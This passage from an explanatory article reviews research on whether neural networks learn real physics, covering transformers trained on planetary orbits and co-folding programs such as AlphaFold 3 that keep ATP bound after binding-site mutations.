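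Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits the numbers, to its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search instead produced five different formulas for five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true state, the search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search alone doesn't explain the nonsensical formulas.

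Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the orbit model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label. At the start of training, the labels for neighboring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones. By the end, the model had learned only a rough ordering of the bins, so it could not reliably calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

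Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise during training to stop errors from building up. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step,

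next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The two position terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network has to supply the acceleration, which comes from gravity.

The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less precisely.

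The two-position network might still fail if the sun lost half its mass. Liu and colleagues used the same mass for the sun in every simulation, so the training data did not show how mass affects the force. They also did not run the inductive bias probe on this network. They chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Researchers who do not know the mechanism would not have that knowledge to guide them.

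Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network. Its internal signals were similar at intersections with the same legal turns, even though the network also had an accurate map. Such grouping therefore does not by itself show that a network lacks a model of its world.

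### Proteins without their binding sites

In biology, researchers can test a predictor by removing a physical cause. Many drugs work by attaching to a *binding site* on a protein, where amino acids, the protein's building blocks, hold the drug in place through their shape and electric charge. *Co-folding* programs predict the structure of the protein and the attached molecule together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these programs: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

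In one experiment, researchers changed the 11 amino acids in the protein CDK2 that hold ATP, an energy-carrying molecule. They replaced all 11 with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold ATP, with bulky phenylalanine, or with amino acids of roughly opposite size and polarity. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four programs |
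|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All placed ATP in the site |
| All glycine | 42% | All kept ATP in the site |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the site, and the others stayed close to it |
| Opposite properties | 0% | ATP stayed in the original site |

The glycine result is the weakest evidence of the three, although it looks like the plainest failure. Masters and colleagues' own simulations suggest that ATP would still often bind, because it also touches the protein's backbone, which the mutations leave in place. As with home advantage, removing an important cause did not remove the whole effect. The other two changes are better tests because the simulations almost completely rule out binding. In several of these cases, the programs predicted structures with overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

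The programs had trained on the CDK2 structure, so they might have recalled it. But three of the four also kept a drug-like molecule in place after the same changes to another protein, MEK1, whose structure with that molecule was not in their training data. Recall of an exact structure therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Masters and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 proteins with attached molecules. For the original proteins, 78 percent of its high-confidence predictions placed the molecule correctly. After the mutations, between 42 and 52 percent of the molecules were still in the same place. AlphaFold 3 therefore moved the molecule in many cases, but we don't know how often it should have, because the researchers ran physical simulations for only a few proteins.

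The format of the test may also exaggerate the failure. A co-folding program has to put the molecule somewhere, even if the molecule would not bind at all. The program could give such a placement a low confidence score, but molecules stayed in place about as often when the score was high as when it was low.

The programs' inputs probably explain this. Before making a prediction, most of the programs search databases for proteins with similar sequences and known structures. Masters and colleagues think changing a few amino acids usually leaves the search results the same, so much of the input still describes the original protein. A football program that estimated each crowd from the attendance at similar past matches would have the same weakness. It would predict a normal home advantage in an empty ground, whatever value of *k* it had learned.

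Changes to the attached molecule produced more varied responses. Masters and colleagues added small chemical groups to glucose, one at a time, to stop it from binding. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its site after the first addition, which the researchers describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose still had an 81 percent chance of binding after one addition and a 6 percent chance after two. Chai-1 therefore correctly predicted that the additions would prevent binding, but one addition too early. Boltz-1 kept the glucose near its original site after every addition.

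The problem seems to have persisted. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites a case in which mutations that reversed the charge around ATP did not move the ATP in the prediction or substantially lower the program's confidence. It also notes that both design and prediction programs tend to do worse on longer proteins, although the same physics applies to short and long proteins.

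*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with the measured structures of mutated proteins, so it doesn't rely on simulations for the right answer. The predicted and actual changes in shape at the mutation site had a correlation of about 0.75, but the predicted changes were also strongly correlated with the ordinary differences between repeated measurements of the unmutated protein. The predictions seem to reflect which parts of a protein are flexible more than how the mutation changes them.
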